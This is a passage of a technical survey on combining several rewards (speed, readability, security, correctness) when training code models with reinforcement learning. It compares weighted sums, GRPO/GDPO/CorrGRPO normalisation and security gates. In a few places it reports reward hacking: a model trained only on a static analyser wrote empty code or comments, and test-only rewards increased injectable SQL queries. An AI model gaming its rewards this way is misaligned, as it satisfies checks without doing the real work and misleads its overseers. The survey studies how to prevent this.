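The same choice arises with Tchebycheff scalarisation, which scores an option by its largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable scores. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a policy's averages, while *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) applies it to each response when training with reinforcement learning. The best score among the secure programs is 0.95 on both attributes. With equal weights, the mixture ranks first when the method is applied to averages, which fall short by 0.325.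 When it is applied to each response, B ranks first with a shortfall of 0.40, compared with 0.65 for A and C. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) goes further and defines Pareto optimality for the whole distribution of outcomes instead of its average.

A deterministic policy can also have this problem. It could write fast, dense code for half the tasks and slow, clear code for the other half, with the same averages. The averages can also change after training. For example, users get only A if a model that learned to write A slightly more often than C is set to always output its most likely program.

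### When weighted sums can reach every compromise

If the aim is a good average outcome, weighted sums are more capable than B's failure suggests. Researchers long believed that the set of achievable averages had an irregular shape, with Pareto-optimal points that no weights could reach. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the set is convex if policies can act at random. For a model that writes one program per request, the argument is short:

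1. Take any two policies, with average scores $J_a$ and $J_b$. For each request, use the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise.
2. The combined policy's average scores are $pJ_a + (1-p)J_b$. Every point on the line between the two outcomes is therefore achievable, which is what makes the set convex.
3. At any point on the boundary of a convex set, one can draw a straight line (or a plane, with three attributes) that touches the set there and has the whole set on one side.
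4. The direction perpendicular to that line gives a set of weights under which no policy scores higher. If the point is Pareto optimal, none of these weights needs to be negative.

This result requires policies that can choose between programs at random. Among policies that always write the same program, B is Pareto optimal, yet no weights select it. Qiu and colleagues show that this can happen whenever policies are deterministic. Once mixtures are allowed, the mixture of A and C dominates B, so B is no longer Pareto optimal and the theorem does not provide a way to obtain it.

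Even when some choice of weights makes a particular trade-off optimal, other trade-offs may be equally good under the same weights. With equal weights, every mixture of A and C earns 0.625, whether the policy writes A 10% or 90% of the time. With slightly more weight on speed, the best policy writes only A. Lu and colleagues point out that almost all weights lead to such a corner, and that under the few that don't, many different mixtures are optimal.

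A more complicated preference over averages doesn't avoid mixtures either. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that, for a class of control problems with $K$ objectives, some optimal policy is always a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies. This holds for any preference that favours improving one objective while the others stay the same.

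### How the KL penalty helps

Lu and colleagues solve the problem of sudden jumps by adding a strongly concave term to the reward, such as the entropy of the policy, which is higher when the policy is more random. Each set of weights then has a single best outcome, which moves smoothly as the weights change. The usual KL penalty has a similar effect. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, give the best policy for a weighted reward with this penalty, which has the same form as the solution behind DPO:

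$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\textstyle\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\Big).$$

Suppose that the reference model writes A, B, C and D equally often and never writes E. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives these policies:

| Weight on speed | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average speed | Average readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 3% | 95% | 0.31 | 0.93 |
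| 0.3 | 6% | 10% | 81% | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 18% | 39% | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| 0.7 | 82% | 11% | 6% | 0.86 | 0.37 |
| 0.9 | 96% | 3% | 1% | 0.93 | 0.31 |

The outcome now changes gradually. With $\beta = 0.01$, the policy would write almost only C at the first two weights and almost only A at the last two. A larger penalty lowers the average reward because the policy keeps writing some inferior programs. With equal weights and $\beta = 0.1$, the average is 0.603 instead of 0.625. Lu and colleagues saw a similar trade-off on simulated robots, where an entropy term made training more stable but too large a term reduced final performance.

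The penalty doesn't produce many balanced programs. B's share is below its original 25% at all five weights, so the smooth change in the averages comes mostly from changing the proportions of A and C.

Zhong and colleagues extend the mixing argument to rewards with a KL penalty. Their proof takes a mixture's penalty to be the average of the two policies' penalties. The actual penalty is never higher than this average and is often lower, which strengthens the argument. For example, if the reference model writes only A and C, equally often, a policy that always writes one of them has a KL divergence of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, but an even mixture of the two such policies has a divergence of zero.

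### Why a trained model may fall short

The theory assumes that the model can represent any distribution over programs and that training finds the best one for each set of weights. Zhong and colleagues consider these assumptions easy to satisfy, but Lee and colleagues call the ability to represent every mixture "an idealization for any single parameterization".

The cautious view seems more realistic. Mixing policies makes the set of outcomes convex, but training adjusts parameters, and averaging the parameters of a model that writes A and one that writes C doesn't produce a model that chooses between them at random. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) points out that the guarantee for weighted sums applies to convex problems, and training a neural network isn't convex. Reinforcement learning also uses only programs that the model samples, so if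 the model never writes the safe `SELECT DISTINCT` query, no choice of reward weights will teach it to.

A small model may face additional trade-offs. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) studies simplified networks that learn several prediction tasks. When a network is too small to fit all the tasks, they compete for its capacity, and weighted sums reach the whole front only under extra conditions. With a large enough network, the front shrinks to a single point that any weights can reach. For code, extra capacity could similarly remove conflicts caused by a model's limited ability, but not inherent ones, such as the conflict between speed and safety in password hashing, which is slow by design.

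### REAL: tests plus a static analyser

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, tested a weighted reward for code in a system called REAL. For a program that runs, the reward is

$$R = \alpha\, r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{function}}.$$

The quality score is 1 if an analyser finds no defects and 0 otherwise. The function score is the share of tests passed. A program that doesn't run gets −1. Yao and colleagues describe the reward as the average of the two scores, so $\alpha = 0.5$. They don't report results for other values of $\alpha$.

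For security tasks, the analyser uses taint analysis. Yao and colleagues designed it to miss as few weaknesses as possible, which tends to cause more false alarms. For maintainability tasks, the analyser is MyPy, which checks Python code for missing or inconsistent type annotations, a much narrower property than readability.

In an early run, Yao and colleagues used only the quality score, and the model learned to write empty code or comments. Adding the test score raises the reward for a working program, but not always by enough. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a function that does nothing is safe but fails every test, so it earns 0.5, the same as E. An additive reward for speed has a similar weakness, since the version Chambon and colleagues tested rewards speed even in wrong programs.

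Yao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models of three sizes with PPO, using three datasets. SecCodePLT+ covers a range of security weaknesses, with 655 training tasks and 164 test tasks. SafeSQL has 339 training tasks and 85 test tasks, all involving database queries at risk of injection, like the customer search. APPS+ covers maintainability, with 2,038 training problems and 519 test problems. The table gives the joint pass rate, the percentage of tasks where the program passed both the analyser and every test.

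| Benchmark | Model size | Original | Fine-tuning | REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecCodePLT+ | 0.5B | 3.7 | 45.7 | 39.6 |
| | 3B | 11.0 | 45.7 | 60.4 |
| | 7B | 11.0 | 46.3 | 61.6 |
| SafeSQL | 0.5B | 20.0 | 55.3 | 69.4 |
| | 3B | 27.1 | 68.2 | 84.7 |
| | 7B | 58.8 | 72.9 | 85.9 |
| APPS+ | 0.5B | 5.0 | 18.9 | 29.1 |
| | 3B | 9.8 | 40.5 | 52.4 |
| | 7B | 10.8 | 46.6 | 62.0 |

REAL did best in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception was the smallest model on SecCodePLT+, and Yao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning needs a reasonably capable model to start from.

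On SecCodePLT+, the fine-tuned 7B model passed all the tests on 86.6% of tasks, more than REAL's 75.6%, but only 51.2% of its programs passed the analyser. Some of those failures may be false alarms, since the model had learned from solutions that were supposed to be safe.

Yao and colleagues also trained models on one score at a time to see what each half of the reward contributes. Each cell gives the percentage of the 7B model's programs that passed the tests, the analyser and both.

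| Reward | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.9 / 39.0 / 11.0 | 64.7 / 88.2 / 58.8 | 59.0 / 15.8 / 10.8 |
| Tests only | 78.0 / 34.8 / 28.7 | 87.1 / 5.9 / 3.5 | 66.7 / 15.0 / 12.1 |
| Analyser only | 34.1 / 83.5 / 28.7 | 63.5 / 100 / 63.5 | 56.5 / 94.4 / 54.1 |
| Both (REAL) | 75.6 / 82.9 / 61.6 | 85.9 / 100 / 85.9 | 66.7 / 92.3 / 62.0 |

On SafeSQL, training only on tests cut the share of programs that passed the analyser from 88.2% to 5.9%. The share also fell below 10% for the two smaller models. Ordinary tests don't penalise injectable queries, so training can make such queries more common if they are an easier way to pass.

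Training only on the analyser lowered the largest model's test pass rate on APPS+ by 2.5 percentage points, a smaller drop than might be expected from the early run. The smallest model's pass rate fell from 19.7% to 4.4%.

REAL came within 2.4 points of the best single-score result in every column for tests and for the analyser. The two goals therefore barely conflicted, and the exact weights may not have mattered much. The experiment is good evidence against leaving an attribute out of the reward, but it offers little guidance on choosing weights for an inherent conflict, such as the one between A and C.

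REAL used the same analyser for the reward and the final quality score, so some of the improvement may come from learning to satisfy that analyser. The same problem affects Yao and colleagues' comparison with a reward that used safety tests instead of the analyser. With that reward, the 7B model's joint pass rate was 31.7% on SecCodePLT+ and 76.5% on SafeSQL, both lower than REAL's, but the analyser still scored quality. Exploit tests would have made the comparison fairer. The effect of security training on other attributes is largely unknown, because none of the security studies that Kadam tabulated reported readability or running time.

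### SecureCodeRL: a security term that never varied

*SecureCodeRL* uses weights of 0.6 for function and 0.4 for security, chosen by judgement to give function slightly more priority. The function score is 0.2 if the program parses, 0.4 if it runs and 0.6 if it prints anything, and the remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. A program that prints output but passes no tests and has no security findings therefore earns $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76$, more than the 0.6 earned by a fully correct program with the worst security score.

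The evaluation used a 1.3-billion-parameter model and 20 prompts for each version. The best version wrote valid Python for 60% of prompts, compared with 45% after fine-tuning, and passed at least one test for only one prompt. Bandit reported no security issues in any program, so the security term added the same 0.4 to every program's reward. The results therefore can't show whether the security reward or its weight had any effect.

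### Choosing weights by their results

Mokhova and colleagues' experts disagreed about code quality, so a trainer is unlikely to find the right exchange rate by asking people for numbers. It is easier to show them what different weights produce:

1. **Fix the units.** Decide what 0 and 1 mean for each attribute and keep the scales fixed. Suppose a different judge compresses the readability scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, using $0.6 + 0.2t$ for an original score of $t$. With equal weights, A now earns 0.805 and C earns 0.545. Restoring the tie requires a weight of only 1/6 on speed. Normalising rewards during training can change the effective weights again.
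2. **Separate the minimums.** Leave attributes that must meet a minimum, such as security, to a gate or constraint. Otherwise, check at what weight the worst acceptable program beats the best unacceptable one.
3. **Rank stored programs.** Apply many different weights to programs that the model has already written. This needs no training and shows where the preferred program changes. In the example, it shows that the choice switches from C to A at 0.5 and that B never wins.
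4. **Train at a few weights.** Start with perhaps five settings, and keep the data and $\beta$ the same. Use a small positive weight at each extreme instead of zero, because a zero weight gives training no reason to prefer the more readable of two equally fast programs. Repeat one setting with a different random seed to see how much the results vary by chance.
5. **Plot the outcomes.** Use new tasks and put average speed on one axis and average readability on the other. Also report the share of programs that are acceptable on both, because the averages can hide a mixture like A and C.
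6. **Fill the gaps, then choose a model.** Evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced outcomes. In the table for $\beta = 0.1$, moving the speed weight from 0.1 to 0.3 raises average speed by 0.05, but moving it from 0.3 to 0.5 raises it by 0.24. Add more weights where the gaps are large, then let the people who will use the code compare the resulting models.

If every model in the sweep writes too few balanced programs, trying more weights is unlikely to help. The trainer can instead use each program's lower score as its reward, or look for better programs to train on.

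Weight sweeps take a lot of compute because each set of weights needs its own training run. In Lee and colleagues' experiments with chat models, training a separate model for each preference took about ten times as long as training one adjustable model.

People who share a model may also want different weights. Zhong and colleagues prove that if each person's weighted objective counts in proportion to how much of the data they label, training gives the same result as using the average of their weights, which may suit none of them. Suppose half of a team wants a weight of 0.9 on speed and the other half wants 0.1, for an average of 0.5. If the model could write a secure program that scored 0.70 on both attributes, the average weights would select it, although half of the team would prefer A and the other half C. The team might still accept that program as a fair compromise. Without it, A and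 C tie, and either choice satisfies only half of the team.

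## Normalising several rewards during reinforcement learning

With several rewards, trainers usually add up each program's weighted rewards and let GRPO normalise the totals. A reward's influence on training then depends on its weight, how widely it varies within the group, and how easy it is to earn.

### Why equal weights can have unequal effects

Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, show where the imbalance comes from. Write reward $k$ as its group mean $\mu_k$ plus its standard deviation $\sigma_k$ times a standardised score $z_k$. The weighted total is then

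$$\sum_k w_k r_k = \sum_k w_k\mu_k + \sum_k w_k\sigma_k z_k.$$

GRPO subtracts the mean, so the first sum disappears. What remains gives each standardised reward a weight of $w_k\sigma_k$.

For the five customer-search programs, the standard deviation is 0.32 for speed and 0.21 for readability. With equal weights, the final advantage has a correlation of 0.75 with speed but only 0.18 with readability. If the judge from the previous section compresses the readability scores to between 0.6 and 0.8, which changes only their scale, the correlation with readability falls to −0.41, so the more readable programs tend to get lower advantages.

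Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. GRPO raised the readability score of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model answered in English, which scored 0.99 for readability because it contained no difficult Japanese words. When the researchers normalised each reward separately before adding them, the model scored 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy.

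### GDPO

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) use the same separate normalisation in *GDPO* and add a further step. They start from a different problem, which they call reward collapse. Suppose a model writes two programs per prompt, and each program can earn one point for passing the tests and one for meeting a speed limit. The totals are 0 and 1 on one prompt, and 0 and 2 on another, where the second program meets both goals.

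The first pair has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71, and the second has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. Under GRPO, both pairs become (−0.71, 0.71), so meeting two goals counts no more than meeting one. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by $n-1$. The figures for programs A to E divide by $n$.)

GDPO normalises each reward within the group first and then adds the results:

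$$\hat{A}_i^{(k)} = \frac{r_i^{(k)} - \mathrm{mean}(r^{(k)})}{\mathrm{std}(r^{(k)})}, \qquad S_i = \sum_k w_k \hat{A}_i^{(k)}.$$

On the second prompt, normalising each reward separately gives (−0.71, 0.71) for each, and the sum is (−1.41, 1.41). The first prompt still gives (−0.71, 0.71), because the reward that neither program earned adds zero.

The last step normalises the sums over the whole batch of prompts:

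$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \mathrm{mean}_{\text{batch}}(S)}{\mathrm{std}_{\text{batch}}(S) + \epsilon}.$$

Each group's sums already average to zero, so this step only divides every advantage by the same number. The second prompt keeps its double-strength signal, and the advantages don't grow as the number of rewards increases. Without this step, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

GDPO doesn't separate every case that GRPO merges. If one program passes only the tests and the other meets only the speed limit, both get an advantage of zero under either method. With equal weights, GDPO also can't separate three programs that each have a total reward of 1, although Liu and colleagues suggest it can. If the first reward is (1, 1, 0) across the three programs, the second must be (0, 0, 1), so the normalised values cancel exactly.

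For the customer search, the two methods give these advantages, before GDPO's batch step:

| Speed and readability, equal weights | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +0.22 | −0.33 | +0.22 | −1.60 | +1.49 |
| GDPO | −0.25 | −0.33 | +0.77 | −1.52 | +1.33 |

A and C tie under GRPO because their totals are equal. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which applied GDPO to image captions, treats such ties as lost information. But if the trainer chose equal weights because a point of speed is worth a point of readability, the tie is correct. GDPO breaks it only because readability happens to vary less than speed in this group.

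*Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection precise by showing that GDPO in effect weights reward $k$ by $w_k/\sigma_k$ on each prompt. Here that puts 60% of the weight on readability and 40% on speed, but the split will differ on the next prompt. GRPO keeps the trainer's chosen trade-off between raw scores, while GDPO gives the rewards equal influence whatever their units. GDPO is therefore more useful when the scales are arbitrary, as with the outputs of two reward models, than when the trainer has carefully fixed what 0 and 1 mean.

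Dividing by a small standard deviation can also amplify noise, as *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows for GRPO with a single reward. This matters particularly for speed. If all the programs for a prompt take nearly the same time, the differences may be timing errors, but GDPO scales them to the same spread as real differences in readability.

### GDPO on code

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 programming problems with three rewards. The first was the share of tests passed. The second was 1 if the response had at most 4,000 tokens and the program passed every test. The third was 1 if the program compiled and ran without errors. Each table cell gives the percentages of tests passed, of responses over the length limit and of programs with errors.

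| Benchmark | Original | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 28.1 / 73.9 / 32.9 | 68.1 / 11.2 / 20.3 | 67.8 / 8.5 / 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 47.3 / 83.0 / 29.7 | 65.6 / 19.3 / 3.9 | 65.6 / 15.8 / 2.5 |
| Codeforces | 46.5 / 82.8 / 27.8 | 69.5 / 16.9 / 2.5 | 69.4 / 13.6 / 1.8 |
| TACO | 28.1 / 78.0 / 48.9 | 44.4 / 14.7 / 30.0 | 45.1 / 10.6 / 28.0 |

GDPO produced fewer overlong responses and fewer errors than GRPO on all four benchmarks, with almost the same pass rates. Without the error reward, GDPO's pass rates were 1.1 to 3.3 points higher than GRPO's. Adding that reward lowered GDPO's pass rate on every benchmark, by up to 3.3 points, so it lost most of its lead in correctness.

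None of these rewards measures how fast or readable the code is. A response includes the model's reasoning, so a shorter one makes the model cheaper to use but doesn't necessarily contain a shorter program. The table also has only one figure per method, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged five training runs for their experiments on tool calling, in which a model has to call the right function with the right arguments, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

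### When changing a weight does little

Liu and colleagues also tested whether a trainer can set priorities through the reward weights. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and reduced the weight on length.

Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses to AIME competition problems exceeded the length limit. The share changed by no more than 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO. Only a weight of 0.25 produced a clear increase. Liu and colleagues attribute this to short answers being much easier to produce than correct ones, so the model learns to be brief first, whatever the weights.

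GDPO's normalisation may add to the problem. It penalises each violation more heavily when violations are rarer, which partly undoes the effect of a lower weight. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are correct and only one is too long. After normalisation, being correct is worth +1 and being too long is worth −3.87. At a length weight of 0.5, a correct but overlong answer has a total of −0.94, so training still discourages it. At 0.25, its total is +0.03.

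Giving the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The original model scored 55.4%, but 85.6% of its responses were overlong. With GRPO, the same change raised accuracy from 50.2% to 53.3% and overlong responses from 2.1% to 29.2%. The weight on the length reward then also worked as intended, and each reduction led to more overlong responses.

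For code, the equivalent is to reward speed only when a program passes its tests. This simple gate changed the priorities more reliably than the weights or the normalisation did.

### CorrGRPO

*CorrGRPO* changes only the number that GRPO divides by. The variance of a total contains the covariance of every pair of rewards:

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\sum_k r_k\Big) = \sum_k\sum_l \mathrm{Cov}(r_k,r_l) = \sum_k\sum_l \sigma_k\sigma_l\rho_{kl},$$

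where $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between rewards $k$ and $l$, and each $r_k$ already includes its weight. A reward with a large spread therefore dominates the denominator. In one example with three rewards, the third accounts for 91% of the total variance, although its correlation with each of the others is only 0.11. CorrGRPO replaces the covariances with correlations:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sqrt{\sum_k\sum_l \rho_{kl}} + \epsilon}, \qquad R_i = \sum_k r_{k,i}.$$

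CorrGRPO keeps the numerator from GRPO, so it scales every advantage in a group by the same factor. A and C still tie, and a reward with a large spread still has more influence on which programs the model learns to write. CorrGRPO changes how much each prompt counts, whereas GDPO also changes the balance between attributes within a prompt.

The two methods also give different results on Liu and colleagues' two-program example. CorrGRPO gives (−0.5, 0.5) for both prompts, because on the second prompt the two rewards are perfectly correlated and the larger denominator cancels the larger total. GDPO treats meeting two goals as twice the achievement, while CorrGRPO treats the second reward as a repeat of the first. Which is right depends on the rewards. Passing the tests and meeting a speed limit are separate achievements even if the same program does both, but compiling and having valid syntax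 are nearly the same achievement.

The code reward has seven parts, none of which covers security or readability. A program earns 0.05 each for the right format, valid syntax and successful compilation, 0.25 for running without errors and 0.60 for passing every test. It can also earn up to 0.30 for structural similarity to the reference solution and, if it passes every test, up to 0.20 for speed. A correct program that takes half as long as the reference earns 0.10 for speed, but loses the same amount if its faster algorithm lowers the similarity score by a third.

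These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 228 LeetCode problems, in percent:

| Training | Solved at the first attempt | Ran without errors | Passing programs faster than the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9 | 80.7 | 44.4 |
| GRPO | 15.8 | 85.5 | 44.7 |
| GDPO | 16.2 | 84.2 | 41.3 |
| CorrGRPO | 24.1 | 80.7 | 51.4 |

CorrGRPO solved 55 problems and GRPO solved 36, but the handling of several rewards may not explain all of this large gain. CISPO, which keeps GRPO's advantages but changes how training limits large updates, solved 21.9% alone and 25.0% with CorrGRPO's denominator. With weights this small, CorrGRPO's denominator is also usually larger than GRPO's, which shrinks the advantages. Running GRPO with its advantages scaled down by a constant would show whether smaller updates account for part of the improvement.

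The speed figures are harder to interpret because they count only programs that pass every test. The earlier figure of 67.9% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model comes from only nine solved problems out of 228, so it represents about six fast programs, compared with about four out of seven for GRPO. The figures for the 7-billion-parameter models also cover different sets of problems, because CorrGRPO solved more problems.

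### How GDPO has done in later comparisons

Several 2026 papers used GDPO as a baseline, and their results give a better idea of how reliable its advantage is. Olaleye and colleagues trained a small model on tool calling with two, three and four rewards. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used science questions. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used tool calling with larger models. The scores are percentages and can be compared only within a row.

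| Comparison | Model | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olaleye and colleagues, two rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.9 | 47.4 |
| Three rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.7 | 44.6 |
| Four rewards | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.9 | 51.6 |
| Liang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7 | 68.0 |
| | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 41.4 | 45.0 |
| Mao and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 64.3 | 63.5 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 67.0 |
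| | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 30.8 | 33.3 |
| *CorrGRPO*, average of four code benchmarks | Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 47.3 | 48.9 |

GDPO and GRPO are within a point of each other in nine of the 13 rows, and GDPO is ahead in the other four. One of those four is weak evidence, because Mao and colleagues' DeepSeek-R1-7B had the same scores after GDPO as before training, while GRPO made it worse. GDPO seems a reasonable default that sometimes helps and rarely hurts, but these results don't support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that it consistently outperforms GRPO.

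### Other ways to combine the signals

Neither GRPO nor GDPO corrects for overlap between rewards. A program must run to pass its tests, so separate rewards for running and passing partly count the same achievement twice. Olaleye and colleagues remove the overlap by whitening the normalised rewards, which makes them uncorrelated, before adding them together. With three and four rewards, their method achieved higher training reward than GDPO in all ten paired runs. On new prompts, however, it was no more accurate with three rewards and about three points less accurate with four.

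Whitening can also reverse a reward. With two rewards weighted $a > b$, the transformation gives the second a negative weight whenever their correlation exceeds

$$\rho^* = \frac{2ab}{a^2+b^2}.$$

In a mathematics run with weights of 1 and 0.3, the correlation began near 0.98, well above the threshold of 0.55, and the average reward for correct formatting fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. The same could happen with code. Suppose 60% of programs run without errors and 50% pass every test. The correlation between the two rewards is then 0.82, which is above the threshold of 0.71 given by *CorrGRPO*'s weights for them, 0.60 and 0.25. Among programs that fail their tests, whitening would then favour those that crash.

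Bai and colleagues combine whitening with a different normalisation, which sorts the programs by score, compresses large gaps between neighbours and maps the results to a bell curve. This stops one extreme score from dominating the group. In their largest experiment, the coding rewards covered correctness and length. The model trained with their method solved 63.8% of LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 60.9% for GRPO and 63.1% for the original model, but either GRPO or the original model did better on two of the four coding benchmarks. They didn't run GDPO at that scale.

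Mao and colleagues work with gradients, the directions in which each reward would change the model. They rank the objectives and aim to remove from each lower-priority gradient anything that interferes with the higher-priority ones. The published formula doesn't do this, because it rewrites the summed gradient in new coordinates and then converts it back, which leaves it unchanged. The gradient changes only in a later step, which limits each coordinate to a range obtained from extra prompts.

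Mao and colleagues' results fit this reading. On a task of extracting terms from product pages, adding only the projection raised completeness from 59.6% to 63.6%, while adding only the limits raised it to 90.2%. They also trained code models with rewards for passing tests, avoiding timeouts, avoiding bugs and keeping a suitable length. GRPO and GDPO were competitive with their method when each model had one attempt at a problem, but their method did better with more attempts.

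Liang and colleagues argue that GDPO still weights rewards, so the attributes continue to compete in each update. Their method, PRISM, trains a separate mode of the model for each reward and combines the modes' predictions when generating text. They report an overall score of 71.3 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, eight points above GDPO, but one of the averages behind that score is wrong. Calculated the same way as the others, PRISM's score is 65.9, a lead of 2.6 points. On DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, where the averages are consistent, it leads by 17.8 points.

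### What normalisation leaves undecided

Normalisation can give two attributes equal influence, but someone still has to decide whether their influence should be equal and how much readability to give up for speed. Normalising each reward separately makes that decision harder to express, because a weight no longer corresponds to a fixed exchange rate between scores.

Normalisation also does not enforce a minimum score for any reward. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), which trains models to act as caregivers, notes that under GDPO a response with a safety violation can still get a positive advantage if its other rewards are high enough. In the customer search example, if security has half the weight of speed and of readability, E's normalised security score of −2 takes 1 off its total, leaving +0.33. Training would then encourage E's injectable query more than A or B.

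The penalty for each insecure program also shrinks as the model writes insecure code more often. If four of five programs were injectable, each of the four would get a normalised security score of only −0.5, and if all five were, each would get 0.

### What to log

The total reward can rise while one attribute gets worse, so a trainer should log each reward separately, before and after normalisation.

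| Log for each reward | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Average score on its original scale | It falls while the total rises |
| Share of groups in which every program has the same score | It is high, so the reward rarely affects training |
| Spread within groups, compared with the spread from scoring one program repeatedly | The two are similar, so normalisation is amplifying noise |
| Correlation with the final advantage | It is near zero or negative for an attribute that should matter |
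| Correlation with each other reward | It is close to 1, so two rewards may be measuring the same thing |
| Largest share of a group's advantages, ignoring signs, that belongs to one program | One program determines most of the update |
| Share of programs below the attribute's minimum that get a positive advantage | It is above zero for security or correctness |
| Score on new prompts, using the measure held back from training | It stays flat or falls while the training reward rises |

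## Using gates and constraints for attributes that must not be traded

With weighted rewards, normalised or not, high scores for speed and readability can offset a security hole. Trainers who want to prevent this have three main options, which differ in what they rule out.

A gate applies to each program and gives the lowest reward to any program that fails the required check, however good it is otherwise. A constraint applies to the policy's average, for example by requiring at least 95% of its programs to be secure. A lexicographic order compares two programs on the most important attribute first and uses the next attribute only to break a tie.

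A 95% constraint permits one insecure program in twenty, and that program can still earn full credit for its speed. A gate gives it no credit. For the customer search, suppose the reward is the average of speed and readability for a secure program and 0 for an insecure one. These are the GRPO advantages with and without the gate:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security term | +0.22 | −0.33 | +0.22 | −1.60 | +1.49 |
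| Security gate | +0.81 | +0.49 | +0.81 | −0.25 | −1.84 |

E goes from the most encouraged program to the most discouraged, and training now also encourages B.

A strict priority order would rank these five programs the same way, but unlike a gate, it also ranks failing programs against each other. With correctness first and security second, a working program with a security hole ranks above a secure program that doesn't work, while a gate on both attributes gives them the same reward.

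Neither a gate nor a priority order guarantees that failures will be rare. Suppose a model can solve a task in two ways. The first is secure only 90% of the time but scores 0.95 when it is, while the second is always secure and scores 0.80. If an insecure program earns 0, the first averages 0.855, so training reinforces it over the second. If an insecure program earns −1, that average falls to 0.755, and training reinforces the second instead. The reward for failing therefore determines how much risk the model will take for a better score. A constraint controls the failure rate directly, so a trainer may want to add one.

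### Four ways to combine correctness and speed

Chambon and colleagues ran the most useful comparison of gates and sums for code. They checked whether each program was correct and whether it was fast enough, then combined the two results into a reward from −1 to 1. The methods they compared differ mainly in the reward they give a program that passes only one check.

| Program | Combined pass/fail | Two-gate | Additive | Speed only |
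|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and fast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct but slow | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Wrong but fast | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong and slow | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The two-gate reward comes closest to a strict priority order, because every correct program scores higher than every wrong one and speed matters only among correct programs. The additive reward is the average of two scores, each 1 or −1, so a fast but wrong program earns as much as a correct but slow one. A model that always writes fast, wrong code averages 0, while one that writes slow code and gets it right half the time averages −0.5. If no program in a group is correct, the additive reward still reinforces the fast ones.

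Chambon and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B with each reward for 10,000 updates on about 1,000 problems. A solution was "fast enough" in one setting if its average percentile against human solutions was within the fastest 30%, and in the other if it finished at least 90% of selected tests within half a second each. Some versions replaced the pass/fail speed score with ten bands or a continuous score, and a multitask version trained on correctness and speed in separate streams of tasks. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that met each standard on 302 new problems.

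| Reward | Ranking: correct | Ranking: correct, faster half | Ranking: correct, fastest 30% | Time limit: correct | Time limit: correct, faster half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined, pass/fail | 46.2 | 31.3 | 19.1 | 46.9 | 29.2 |
| Combined, ten bands | 45.6 | 30.1 | 18.6 | 46.2 | 24.8 |
| Two-gate, pass/fail | 47.6 | 29.8 | 17.8 | 45.7 | 26.1 |
| Two-gate, ten bands | 47.1 | 27.5 | 15.5 | 46.6 | 22.1 |
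| Two-gate, continuous | 47.6 | 24.3 | 12.7 | – | – |
| Additive, pass/fail | 35.8 | 25.4 | 15.1 | 39.1 | 24.4 |
| Additive, ten bands | 39.5 | 25.4 | 15.0 | 42.2 | 21.9 |
| Multitask, pass/fail | 30.3 | 21.8 | 13.6 | 38.0 | 22.7 |
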